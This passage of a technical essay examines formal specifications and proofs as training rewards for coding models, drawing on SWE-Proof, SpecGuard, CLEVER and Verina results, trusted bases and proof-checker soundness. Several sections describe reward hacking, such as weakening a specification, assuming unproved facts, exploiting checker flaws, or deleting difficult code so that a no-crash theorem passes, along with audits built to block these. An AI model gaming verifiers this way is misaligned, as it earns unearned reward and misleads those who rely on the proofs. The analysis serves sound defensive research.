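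The simplest of their three methods is a program of about 300 lines that looks for postconditions that ignore the input or leave part of the output unconstrained. It doesn't run the verifier, and it gave the first hint of five of the ten faults.

With the second method, a tester writes small proofs about particular inputs and outputs. For example, the tester might try to prove that a sorting specification rejects [42, 500] as the result for [42, 1, 500]. If that proof fails, the tester tries to prove that the specification accepts this result. If the second proof succeeds, the specification has a fault.

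The third method mutates the specification instead of the program. If the existing program still verifies under a stricter specification, the original allows behaviour that the program doesn't have. A person then decides whether anyone would want that behaviour. Goldweber and colleagues counted 13 false alarms among the 61 surviving mutations across all their experiments.

Two of the faults were in a verified library from Amazon for encrypting data. A program that returned a single zero byte for every message would have met the specification. The library's actual code appeared to be correct, but a model rewarded for meeting that specification would not have needed to encrypt anything.

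Faults in a specification can also hide each other. QBFT is a protocol from the Ethereum ecosystem that keeps a group of computers in agreement even if some of them misbehave. Its specification of what an attacker can do had three faults. One restricted the attacker too much, and the other two allowed things that should have been impossible. The safety proof passed with all three faults present, but it failed when Goldweber and colleagues removed the excessive restriction.

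Finding one of the ten faults took an hour or two, and writing a full set of small proofs for the larger systems took up to several days. That much time is reasonable for an important system but not for each of several thousand training tasks.

### Comparing a specification with a second one

Another option is to have two authors write specifications from the same description and try to prove them equivalent. Verina and CLEVER, two benchmarks in Lean, allow this because each task comes with a description and a reference specification.

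Feng and colleagues had language models write specifications for 188 Verina tasks. A prover showed that 150 were equivalent to the reference specifications, and the team inspected the other 38 by hand. In 16 cases, they judged the reference wrong. They found only five faults in the generated specifications, three that contradicted the task and two that added requirements such as a tie-breaking rule. Random tests had missed the three serious faults because every test example happened to satisfy the faulty conditions.

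*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports proofs of equivalence for 180 of 187 Verina tasks (96.3%). Models can therefore write correct specifications for most short, clearly described exercises.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave all 161 CLEVER tasks to three coding agents, which used Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Depending on the model, the agents wrote specifications that they judged to be valid readings of the description for 87.0% to 98.8% of the tasks. But no agent could prove more than 67 of its specifications equivalent to the reference.

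The main reason was faulty references. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of the 161, and the CLEVER team accepted all of them. In 48 of the 80, the fault was a mistake in writing Lean. A common one was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q", which turns a requirement on some inputs into a requirement on all of them. Random tests by Feng and colleagues had flagged only 18 CLEVER tasks.

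For another 13 tasks, the description had more than one defensible reading, and Claude never chose the same one as the reference. Asking for several readings didn't help much, since only 15 of the 290 alternative specifications Claude wrote for 105 tasks were equivalent to the reference.

Trying to prove programs correct revealed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. For most of the others, the agents wrote programs and proved that they met the faulty specification, in up to 34 cases per agent. In training, all of those programs would have earned the reward, whether or not they did what the description asked.

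Failure to find an equivalence proof doesn't show that two specifications differ, as *Beyond Type-checking* notes about its own results on both benchmarks. A successful proof can also be vacuous. CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if every program that meets one also meets the other, which is automatically true when no program can meet either. Sosso and colleagues found two such cases. Proving first that a valid output exists for every input would rule them out.

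### SWE-Proof: 500 real issues

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these checks and applies them to real software. It provides formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, using language models to write the specifications and proofs.

In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib partly cuts off a histogram. The specification for this issue requires the plot's bounds to form the tightest box around the data. Every point must lie inside the box, and at least one point must touch each side. Without the second condition, an enormous box would pass.

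For each issue, the team also has a reference program that fixes the bug, written in the verifier's language, and a version of the old code. Axioms describe the existing functions that the new code calls, so that nobody has to verify the whole project. The specification must then pass several mechanical gates:

- The reference program must verify.
- The old, faulty code must fail.
- Most small mutations of the reference program must fail.
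- The proof must not use commands that skip steps.

Next, language models test the remaining specifications for flaws. They look for correct behaviour that the specification rejects, try to write incorrect programs that pass verification, and search for inputs on which an axiom is false. Another check compares the reference program with the repaired repository code on at least 100,000 generated inputs. Any counterexample sends the task back for revision.

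The team names three boundaries that no proof crosses:

1. **Between the intent and the specification.** The intent exists only as an issue description, some tests and a human-written patch.
2. **Between an axiom and the existing function it describes.** The axiom is in the verifier's language and the function usually is not.
3. **Between the verified program and the Python patch that runs.** Somebody has to translate one into the other.

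Tests and language-model auditors cover these boundaries, so errors there are less likely but still possible. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of larger tasks, the method worked for 242 of 266 Python tasks. Most of the rest involved changes, such as renaming code, that preconditions and postconditions can't express.

The team then tested Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help. In this table, an issue counts as resolved if the patch passes the hidden tests:

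| What the model received, besides the issue and the repository | Issues resolved, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The ranges cover three verifiers. With a correct formal specification, the average was 95.1%, about ten points higher than when the model worked alone. Roughly three of those points could come from the model learning where the fix belongs. The model did no better with a specification it wrote itself than it did alone.

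Structured English did slightly better than formal specifications on the hidden tests, so the benefit seems to come from a correct specification's content rather than its formality. The supplied specifications also contain information that a model would not normally have. The team's agents could see the correct patch and the hidden tests when they wrote the specifications, and they adjusted each one until a program that met it would pass those tests. A separate gate screened for specifications that gave away the fix, which is different from giving away a detail of the required behaviour.

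A patch can pass the hidden tests and still be wrong. An adversarial auditor wrote new tests that the human patch passed and the model's patch failed, which reduced the success rate of the model working alone from 85.0% to 58.2%. Of the 425 patches that had passed the hidden tests, 134 failed the new ones, or nearly a third. The abstract gives the loss as a quarter of the passing patches, but the 26.8 points are a share of all 500 issues. Some of the 134 patches may be acceptable, because a patch can differ from the human one where the issue leaves the behaviour open.

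Ma, Mikek and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close this gap. The same audit rejected patches written with structured English for 17.8% of all issues. When the team required a proof against the correct formal specification, the success rate fell by only 0.9 points. But the auditor compared the structured-English patches with the human patch, while the patches with proofs had to pass a verifier and a panel of judges. Running the auditor on both groups would be a fairer test.

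### How good the model's own specifications were

The abstract of *SWE-Proof* reports that 56% of the specifications the model wrote itself pass an audit, but also that 92% fail when the issue is unresolved and 51% fail when it is resolved. These figures seem to conflict, because a 56% pass rate implies an overall failure rate of 44%, which can't be the average of two higher rates.

The figures come from different experiments. For the 56%, the model had to write only a specification and a program that met it, and did not have to write a patch. The 56% is the average of the three verifiers' pass rates over all 500 issues, which were 46.0%, 60.0% and 61.4%.

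The other two figures come from the experiment in which the model wrote a specification and also repaired the code. About 15% of the patches did not resolve the issue, and 92.3% of those came with a specification that failed the audit. Of the patches that did resolve the issue, 50.5% came with a specification that failed. Together, these figures imply that only about 43% of the specifications in this experiment passed.

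In the specification-only experiment, the most common fault was omission. On average, 42.5% of the specifications left out some function or behaviour that the issue required, while 3.9% were too weak about the functions they covered and 13.1% were too strong. Mutation testing is poorly suited to finding omissions because it changes the program that the specification describes, not the parts of the project that the specification leaves out. One way to look for omissions is to link the specification to individual requirements in the description, as Ye, Yang and colleagues do for Lean specifications in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*.

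The auditors were language models, so these rates are estimates. About half of the resolved issues had a faulty specification, so the model could often repair the code even when it could not state formally what the repair should do. Rewarding the model for meeting its own specification would therefore add little information about whether the repair was right.

### SpecGuard: proving that a description and its tests conflict

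Biyani and Dvijotham look for faulty tasks before a coding agent starts work. Their system, SpecGuard, checks whether a task's tests contradict its description. It uses three agents, all running on the same language model:

- The first reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended result.
- The second translates the tests into Lean without correcting them.
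- The third writes a connector, which passes each tested input to the function and compares the result with the one the test demands.

If they differ, Lean can prove that no program f satisfies both sides:

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f).

For example, an issue in the web framework Django is a request for four-digit years, so that year 1 becomes "0001". An altered test requires "001". The Lean function returns "0001", and a short calculation proves that this conflicts with the test.

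The main evaluation used 349 SWE-bench tasks whose tests the researchers had deliberately corrupted. They compared SpecGuard with a judge that took the majority of five verdicts from a language model. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol and had access to only the corrupted tests.

| | SpecGuard | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflicts proved in Lean | 51.1% | none |
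| Conflicts declared to be fine | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| No verdict on a conflict | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on the original tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard has a much lower miss rate than the judge, but it did not detect more conflicts. Its miss rate is lower because it often gives no verdict where the judge wrongly approves the task. A team choosing training tasks can use this by discarding every task that SpecGuard doesn't approve. Biyani and Dvijotham estimate that this would remove about 92% of the conflicted tasks and about 24% of the good ones.

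Lean guarantees that the proof is valid, but not that the two translations match the original task. One annotator examined 60 certificates from four models and judged 52 of them faithful, two weak and six spurious. In one spurious case, a test wrongly required saving a plot to raise an error. The verdict happened to be correct, but the connector reported a mismatch without checking what the test required, so Lean would have accepted the same proof for any test. All 60 certificates came from tasks with real conflicts, so the audit doesn't show how often Lean certifies a conflict that isn't there.

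Of 99 wrong verdicts that the researchers examined, 69% came from the connector between the two translations and none from Lean's proof checking. Naturally occurring conflicts were also harder to settle than deliberate ones. On 22 cases from recent GitHub projects, SpecGuard found nine conflicts and proved eight of them, wrongly approved one task, and gave no verdict on twelve.

### How far agreement can stand in for intent

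Each of these mechanical checks compares one formal object with another, such as a specification with a program, a test or a second specification. A disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong, but both can be wrong in the same way and still agree. Adding a third object leads to the regress described earlier, in which a person still has to compare the last formula with what they want. Goldweber and colleagues accept this and call proving a specification correct "ultimately impossible".

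The reply is that checks can make undetected errors rare without ever proving that there are none. Let e be the probability that a specification is wrong, and s the probability that a second, separately written specification repeats the same error. A comparison then misses an error with probability

e × s.

If e is 10% and s is 5%, one specification in 200 has an error that goes unnoticed. But if the description is misleading and both authors misread it the same way, s is close to 100% and the comparison catches almost no errors.

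The CLEVER results give a rough idea of s. Sosso and colleagues counted 81 tasks with a faulty reference or a faulty helper function. Across all agents and runs, a generated specification was provably equivalent to the reference on only five of them. In one of Claude's runs, keeping only tasks with an equivalence proof would have retained 56 of the 80 sound references and none of the faulty ones. A training team with plenty of tasks could tolerate losing 30% of the good ones.

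This estimate is probably too favourable. Most of the faults were slips in writing Lean, which two authors seldom make in the same place. The list of faulty tasks also came mainly from cases where Claude disagreed with the reference, so a task where they shared a misreading would probably have counted as sound. The other two models rarely objected to the tasks on the sound list, but they were trained on much of the same text as Claude and may misread a description in the same way.

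Only a person can settle what an ambiguous description means, so it makes sense to ask about the cases that matter. TiCoder, a system by Lahiri and colleagues, has a language model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they differ. It then shows the user a test and asks whether the result is right. If the request is to find the elements two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats.

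In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The study was small, used benchmark problems, and measured how well people judged programs, not whether a formal specification matched their intent. Even so, examples are much easier to judge than formulas. The user with the customer log may not notice that Find's postconditions require the oldest entry, but would probably notice that searching [7, 5, 7] for 7 should not return 0.

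TiCoder asks the user a question only when the candidate programs disagree. When Councilman and colleagues asked six models to copy a file, all six copied it from the wrong machine, so comparing their programs would not have prompted a question about which machine the user meant. In such cases, a tool could take an example, change its output, and ask the user to choose between the original and altered outputs, even if no model had produced the altered one.

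For many training tasks, there is no user to ask. The description may be an old bug report or a programming exercise, and an annotator hired to answer questions about it has only the text the models were given. The annotator can still reject an absurd answer, such as an empty list of shared elements. But when the text supports two readings, the annotator has to pick one, and the specification then records the annotator's intent instead of the original author's.

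## Whether the checker and the supply of proofs are further limits

The reward can fail even when the specification matches the intent. The checker may accept a faulty proof, the proof may apply to a machine that differs from the real one, or the model may find no proof for a correct program. Anyone who claims that only the specification still limits these rewards has to show that such failures are rare or are themselves specification errors.

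### What an accepted proof assumes

A proof about a program relies on a mathematical model M of the language or machine that runs it, and usually on some axioms A, which the checker accepts without proof. An accepted proof therefore establishes only that

M and A together imply that program p meets φ.

If M describes the real machine incorrectly, or if A contains a false statement, a program can fail even with a valid proof. The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to hold for the running program. For Find, it includes the part of Dafny that turns the program into proof obligations, the solver that proves them, the compiler that translates the verified code, and the computer that runs the result.

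Some projects publish a list of what they trust. The Ethereum Foundation did so for Lean proofs about SP1, a system that must follow the rules of RISC-V, an open processor design. The list includes the standard formal model of RISC-V, the tools that translate this model and SP1's own rules into Lean, and the theorem statements with their axioms. It would also include Lean's runtime, the code that supports Lean programs while they run, if the project had to execute a Lean program.

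### Where bugs turn up in verified software

In 2011, researchers tested C compilers, including CompCert, with randomly generated programs. They found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its optimisation passes, which came with proofs.

The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) cites that result and reports a similar one for the version of zlib that Claude wrote and verified in Lean. Its author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent search the code for bugs. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

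About 105 million fuzzing runs exposed no memory errors in the verified code. They did expose one in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++ and which every compiled Lean program needs, and a way to crash the part of the library that reads archive files, for which nobody had proved any theorems. Lean's design already prevents most memory errors, so finding none in the verified code is less impressive than it sounds. Fuzzing for crashes also reveals little about whether a program returns the right data.

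In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen, which develops verified cryptography, describes the same pattern over a longer period. It reports that, over a decade and several projects, bugs appeared repeatedly in unverified wrappers and interface code, while large verified components stayed free of them.

Some of these failures are specification errors. People who install an archive tool want all of it to work, but the theorems covered only compression and decompression, so φ left out part of ψ.

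The runtime bug is harder to classify. The theorems were as intended, but they relied on a model M in which Lean always allocates memory correctly. One could call M an unstated part of the specification, because someone wrote it and no proof can show that it matches reality. In practice, though, the author of a training task can correct φ but not M, and a single repair to the runtime fixes the bug for every Lean program.

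A checker may accept an invalid proof even when φ, M and A are all right. This error lies outside the specification, however broadly that term is defined, so the claim that the specification is the only remaining limit also requires a checker that is sound in practice.

### Shrinking the trusted base

A proof about machine code requires less trust than one about source code, because it covers the instructions the processor runs, so a compiler bug can't invalidate it. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the entire run of a Linux program on x86, the processor design in most PCs and servers. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, which most comparable projects use.

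Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) apply the approach to xv6, a whole operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. AI agents wrote about 1.6 million lines of Rocq proof for the kernel and the programs running on it. This is around 240 lines of proof per line of kernel code, compared with 23 for seL4. The length matters less than it once did, because Rocq checks the proof and nobody has to read it. The remaining trusted base is Rocq's checker and the hardware model.

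The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, one in the standard RISC-V model, and one in the tool that translates this model into Lean. The SP1 proofs rely on the same model and a similar translation, although the last two bugs do not necessarily affect them. Trying to prove real software correct against M can thus reveal errors in M, but only in the parts the software depends on.

Developers can also verify the checker itself. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for the kind of proofs that Sun wanted the Linux kernel to accept, and a proof that the checker is sound. Its developers ran Keel and the unverified BCF checker on about 64 million altered certificates. Keel never crashed or hung, while the BCF checker failed on some inputs. Keel was still worth testing because its soundness proof assumes that the compiled C code behaves according to a formal model of C.

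None of this removes the hardware from the trusted base. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the bits in a neighbouring row. A proof that relies on a hardware model without this effect doesn't rule out the errors it causes.

### Checkers and dishonest authors

Most proof assistants were built for people who want their own proofs to be right. They let users add axioms, mark claims as trusted, and extend the notation and proof search with their own code. These features help honest users, but they also give a dishonest user more to exploit than the kernel alone would. The logic can have flaws as well, and once someone can prove one false statement, they can prove any statement. In early 2026, the issue tracker for the proof assistant Agda listed 83 reports of false statements being proved, nine of which were still open.

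Reinforcement learning makes this more serious because a model that exploits a flaw in the checker can earn reward on every task, including tasks it can't solve honestly, while a weak specification gives undeserved reward on only one. This resembles the collapse that Egashira and colleagues produced with a grader that rewarded a single word on every question.

The reply is that checkers lack protection because few people have needed it, and that engineers can add it. Lean's convenience features sit outside its kernel, so a separate program can ignore them and check only the finished proof. Lean now has such a tool, Comparator, which is meant to guard against dishonest authors by checking that the proof establishes the theorem as originally stated. The company Axiom uses it to constrain an AI agent that writes proofs. People at Axiom still review the specification and the translation of the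 code into Lean, because Comparator can't check whether these match what people intended.

Requiring a second, independent kernel to accept each proof adds further protection to the reward, because a false proof then has to exploit a flaw in both kernels. A 2026 presentation on Lean points out that disagreement between independent kernels also exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Carneiro's checker shows that the extra overhead can be modest. Dafny's users have no equally simple option, since the solver doesn't normally output a complete proof for a second program to check.

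There is little evidence so far of models attacking proof checkers. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude Opus never added hidden axioms, as far as the project's developers could tell. When a mistake in the trusted base weakened a theorem, Claude proved the stronger version anyway. However, this was a single supervised project, and nobody was training Claude on the checker's results.

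### An audit that overrides the verifier

A model can also cheat while the checker works as designed. It can weaken the specification, or use a verifier command that assumes a fact without proof. Ma and colleagues run an integrity audit on every submission to block both routes. The audit compares the specifications, as described earlier, and checks the proof for added assumptions, axioms and unproved lemmas, and for instructions to leave part of the program unverified.

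The score of a submission combines the audit with the partial credit described earlier:

s = Ω − a − 3b + 2v.

Here a is 1 if the specification has changed, b is 1 if the proof check fails, and v is 1 if the verifier accepts the program and the audit finds nothing wrong. Each is 0 otherwise. The paper's formula makes the bonus depend only on the proof check, but according to the text, the bonus is also lost if the specification has changed.

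Ω measures how much of the proof is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team sorts the proof obligations into categories and computes

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c,

where r_c is the share of obligations in category c that the program meets, and w_c is the weight of that category. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have a weight of 1. Preconditions and safety conditions such as array bounds have 0.5, while loop invariants and termination have 0.25. The sums include only the categories that the task requires.

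Suppose that the fixed list of obligations for Find contains just its three postconditions, and that GRPO compares four attempts:

| Attempt | Ω | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct loop with both invariants | 1 | 3 | +1.45 |
| Correct loop without invariant (B) | 0.67 | 0.67 | +0.14 |
| The same loop, with the third postcondition deleted | 1 | 0 | −0.23 |
| The same loop, with the missing fact assumed | 1 | −2 | −1.35 |

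The second attempt leaves one postcondition unproved but scores higher than the two that remove the problem by cheating. In general, an incomplete proof without cheating scores between 0 and 1, a verified program with a changed specification scores between −1 and 0, and a program that fails the proof check scores −2 at most.

An attempt that never submits anything scores −1.5, to keep the model from learning to give up. Changing the specification scores higher than that, so if half the attempts in a group changed it and the rest never submitted, GRPO would make changing it more likely. This matters little once a task produces some honest partial proofs, and Ma and colleagues report that even the untrained model's failed attempts had an average Ω far above zero.

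The audit has no access to ψ, so it cannot detect a specification that was wrong from the start. If the user with the customer log supplies Find's three postconditions, the audit receives the same input it would get from someone who wants the first match. The proof check also lets the model use any assumption the task's author wrote, even a false one. An axiom about existing code in SWE-Proof, for example, could be false.

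### How often models find a proof

Even if the checker is trustworthy, a correct program earns no reward until the model finds a proof that the checker accepts. Amrollahi and colleagues measured how often models find such proofs in Lean. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote one program per task for two benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench, and then made the two rounds of proof attempts described earlier.

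| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 15.3% | 18.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Proved wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed the tests, neither proved nor refuted | 59.8% | 53.4% | 38.6% | 28.1% |
| Failed a test | 5.3% | 4.2% | 39.9% | 34.0% |
| Failed Lean's type check | 19.6% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

Of the 142 Verina programs by Opus 4.6 that passed their tests, only 29 had a proof. None of the other 113 was proved wrong, so they may all be correct. But a counterexample is also hard to produce here, because the model has to guess a specific input and then prove that the program fails on it. A proof-checked reward would give all 113 a 0, the same as a program that doesn't work.

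These rates depend heavily on the conditions. Each call to a model could return at most 4,096 tokens, or a few pages of text, which is very little for a Lean proof. The models could read Lean's error messages between attempts, but they did not work as agents that build a long proof over many steps.

Ma and colleagues report much higher rates. Before training, their largest model already verified 66.1% of held-out DafnyBench tasks that required both code and proof. After training, it verified 93.5%. When they instead trained it to imitate the benchmark's own solutions, the rate fell to 53.2%. Claude Opus 4.7, without any of this training, verified 97.6% of the same tasks.

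The two benchmarks are not comparable. Dafny's solver fills in many steps that a Lean proof has to spell out, and DafnyBench consists largely of textbook algorithms and small libraries. Ma and colleagues also let the model work with the verifier for up to 20 turns. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are neighbouring versions, so the difference between 15.3% and 97.6% probably comes mostly from the tools, the tasks and the budget.

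Smaller models gained less from the training. One with 14 billion parameters went from 41.8% to 50.0%. Ma and colleagues found that the mid-sized models often wrote correct invariants but ran out of turns before finishing the proof.

Proofs also remain harder to write when the code is fixed. In a second kind of task, the model received a correct program and had to supply only the missing annotations. The trained 35-billion-parameter model solved 76.7% of these tasks from DafnyBench, compared with 95.4% for Opus 4.7. The trained model did better when it also had to write the code, perhaps because it could then choose a program that was easy to prove. The 76.7% figure is more relevant to existing software, which people don't want to rewrite just to make a proof easier.

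### What a proof specialist can and cannot repair

Ma and colleagues used that second task to train a separate proof-specialist model. When the main model submits a program, the specialist removes its annotations and writes new ones, and the submission receives the better of the two scores. In 165 of 1,589 held-out attempts, the main model's version failed and the specialist's version passed. Without the specialist, the final rate on DafnyBench was 88.7% instead of 93.5%.

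A specialist like this can also reduce the harm from a weak specification. In the earlier group of eight attempts at Find, where the specification omitted the third postcondition, four correct loops failed only because they lacked an invariant. If a specialist supplied the missing invariants, all eight programs would pass, and J, the gap in acceptance rates between right and wrong programs, would rise from −0.8 to 0.

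Every attempt would then earn the same reward, so the update would no longer favour the wrong programs, but it wouldn't favour the right ones either. More proofs can't raise J above 0 on this task as long as all the wrong programs pass, and only a better specification can make some of them fail.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest supply of proofs so far comes from a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines from outside what these proofs cover.

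The project generated its specifications mechanically from the libraries' existing fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that pass generated input to a library and call some of its functions. For each of 239 harnesses, it compiled the harness and its library into a single RISC-V program and generated a theorem that this program never crashes.

Each theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB. The program must finish normally, without memory errors or failed assertions, however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places the program's data in memory. The size limit is a precondition of the theorem, and the team can raise it by generating and proving a new theorem. An exhaustive search could never get through so many inputs, so the proof doesn't rely on one. The models cover only single-threaded programs.

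Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs. Some appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach.

When Claude found a bug, it changed the library, and the project generated a new theorem for the changed program. Claude could therefore have satisfied the theorem by removing the difficult code, since a program that does nothing never crashes. To prevent this, the project penalised changes, gave extra credit for proofs of which inputs a change affects, and logged and audited every change. The theorem does not require the library to still do its job, so these measures protect that part of the intent.

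Some of the theorems cover more than crashes. For example, some harnesses check that decompressing compressed data returns the original, so a proof that the check never fails also establishes this. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to the published standard for its data format.

### Deeper specifications need harder proofs

Lim and colleagues argue that fuzz harnesses are poor specifications because a harness usually calls a few functions in one fixed order. They illustrate this with a small library that opens, reads and closes a data stream. Its read function should never return more than the remaining data, but it mistakenly compares the requested amount with the size of the whole stream.

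The harness reads only once, when all the data remains, so the comparison is right and the proof succeeds. A normal program might read 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then ask for another 40. The second request is still below 64, so the function reads 16 bytes past the end. The proof is valid, but the library has a memory error that ordinary users could trigger.

The gap is wide in practice. In 29 of the libraries, an average of 22.1% of the functions that other programs can call appeared in the harnesses. Lim and colleagues had AI agents write new harnesses that turn the input into an arbitrary sequence of permitted calls, and these reached 89.3%. The percentages don't measure the larger benefit of trying the calls in different orders. Testing with the new harnesses exposed further bugs.

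These theorems are much harder to prove, and Lim and colleagues released them as open challenges. A proof about a fixed sequence of calls can follow the program from one call to the next, but a proof about sequences of any length needs an invariant that holds for every state that permitted calls can produce. For the small library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the stream. Real libraries need invariants about memory that many calls share, and the proof has to work at the level of machine code. Proofs for the 123 libraries were thus feasible partly because their specifications required so little.

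More capable models will probably prove some of these theorems. The supply of proofs has grown quickly, and both training and better tools increase it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reaches the same conclusion as Lim and colleagues, that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models of the system as proofs have become easier to produce. The trusted base is also getting smaller, but stronger models are better at finding its remaining flaws, so developers have to keep hardening their checkers.

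Making proofs easier to produce would not have allowed Lim and colleagues to include two of the libraries they left out. OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which encrypt internet connections, each offer more than 2,000 functions, so a harness for either would have been too long for people to review properly. The team would not trust an unreviewed specification.
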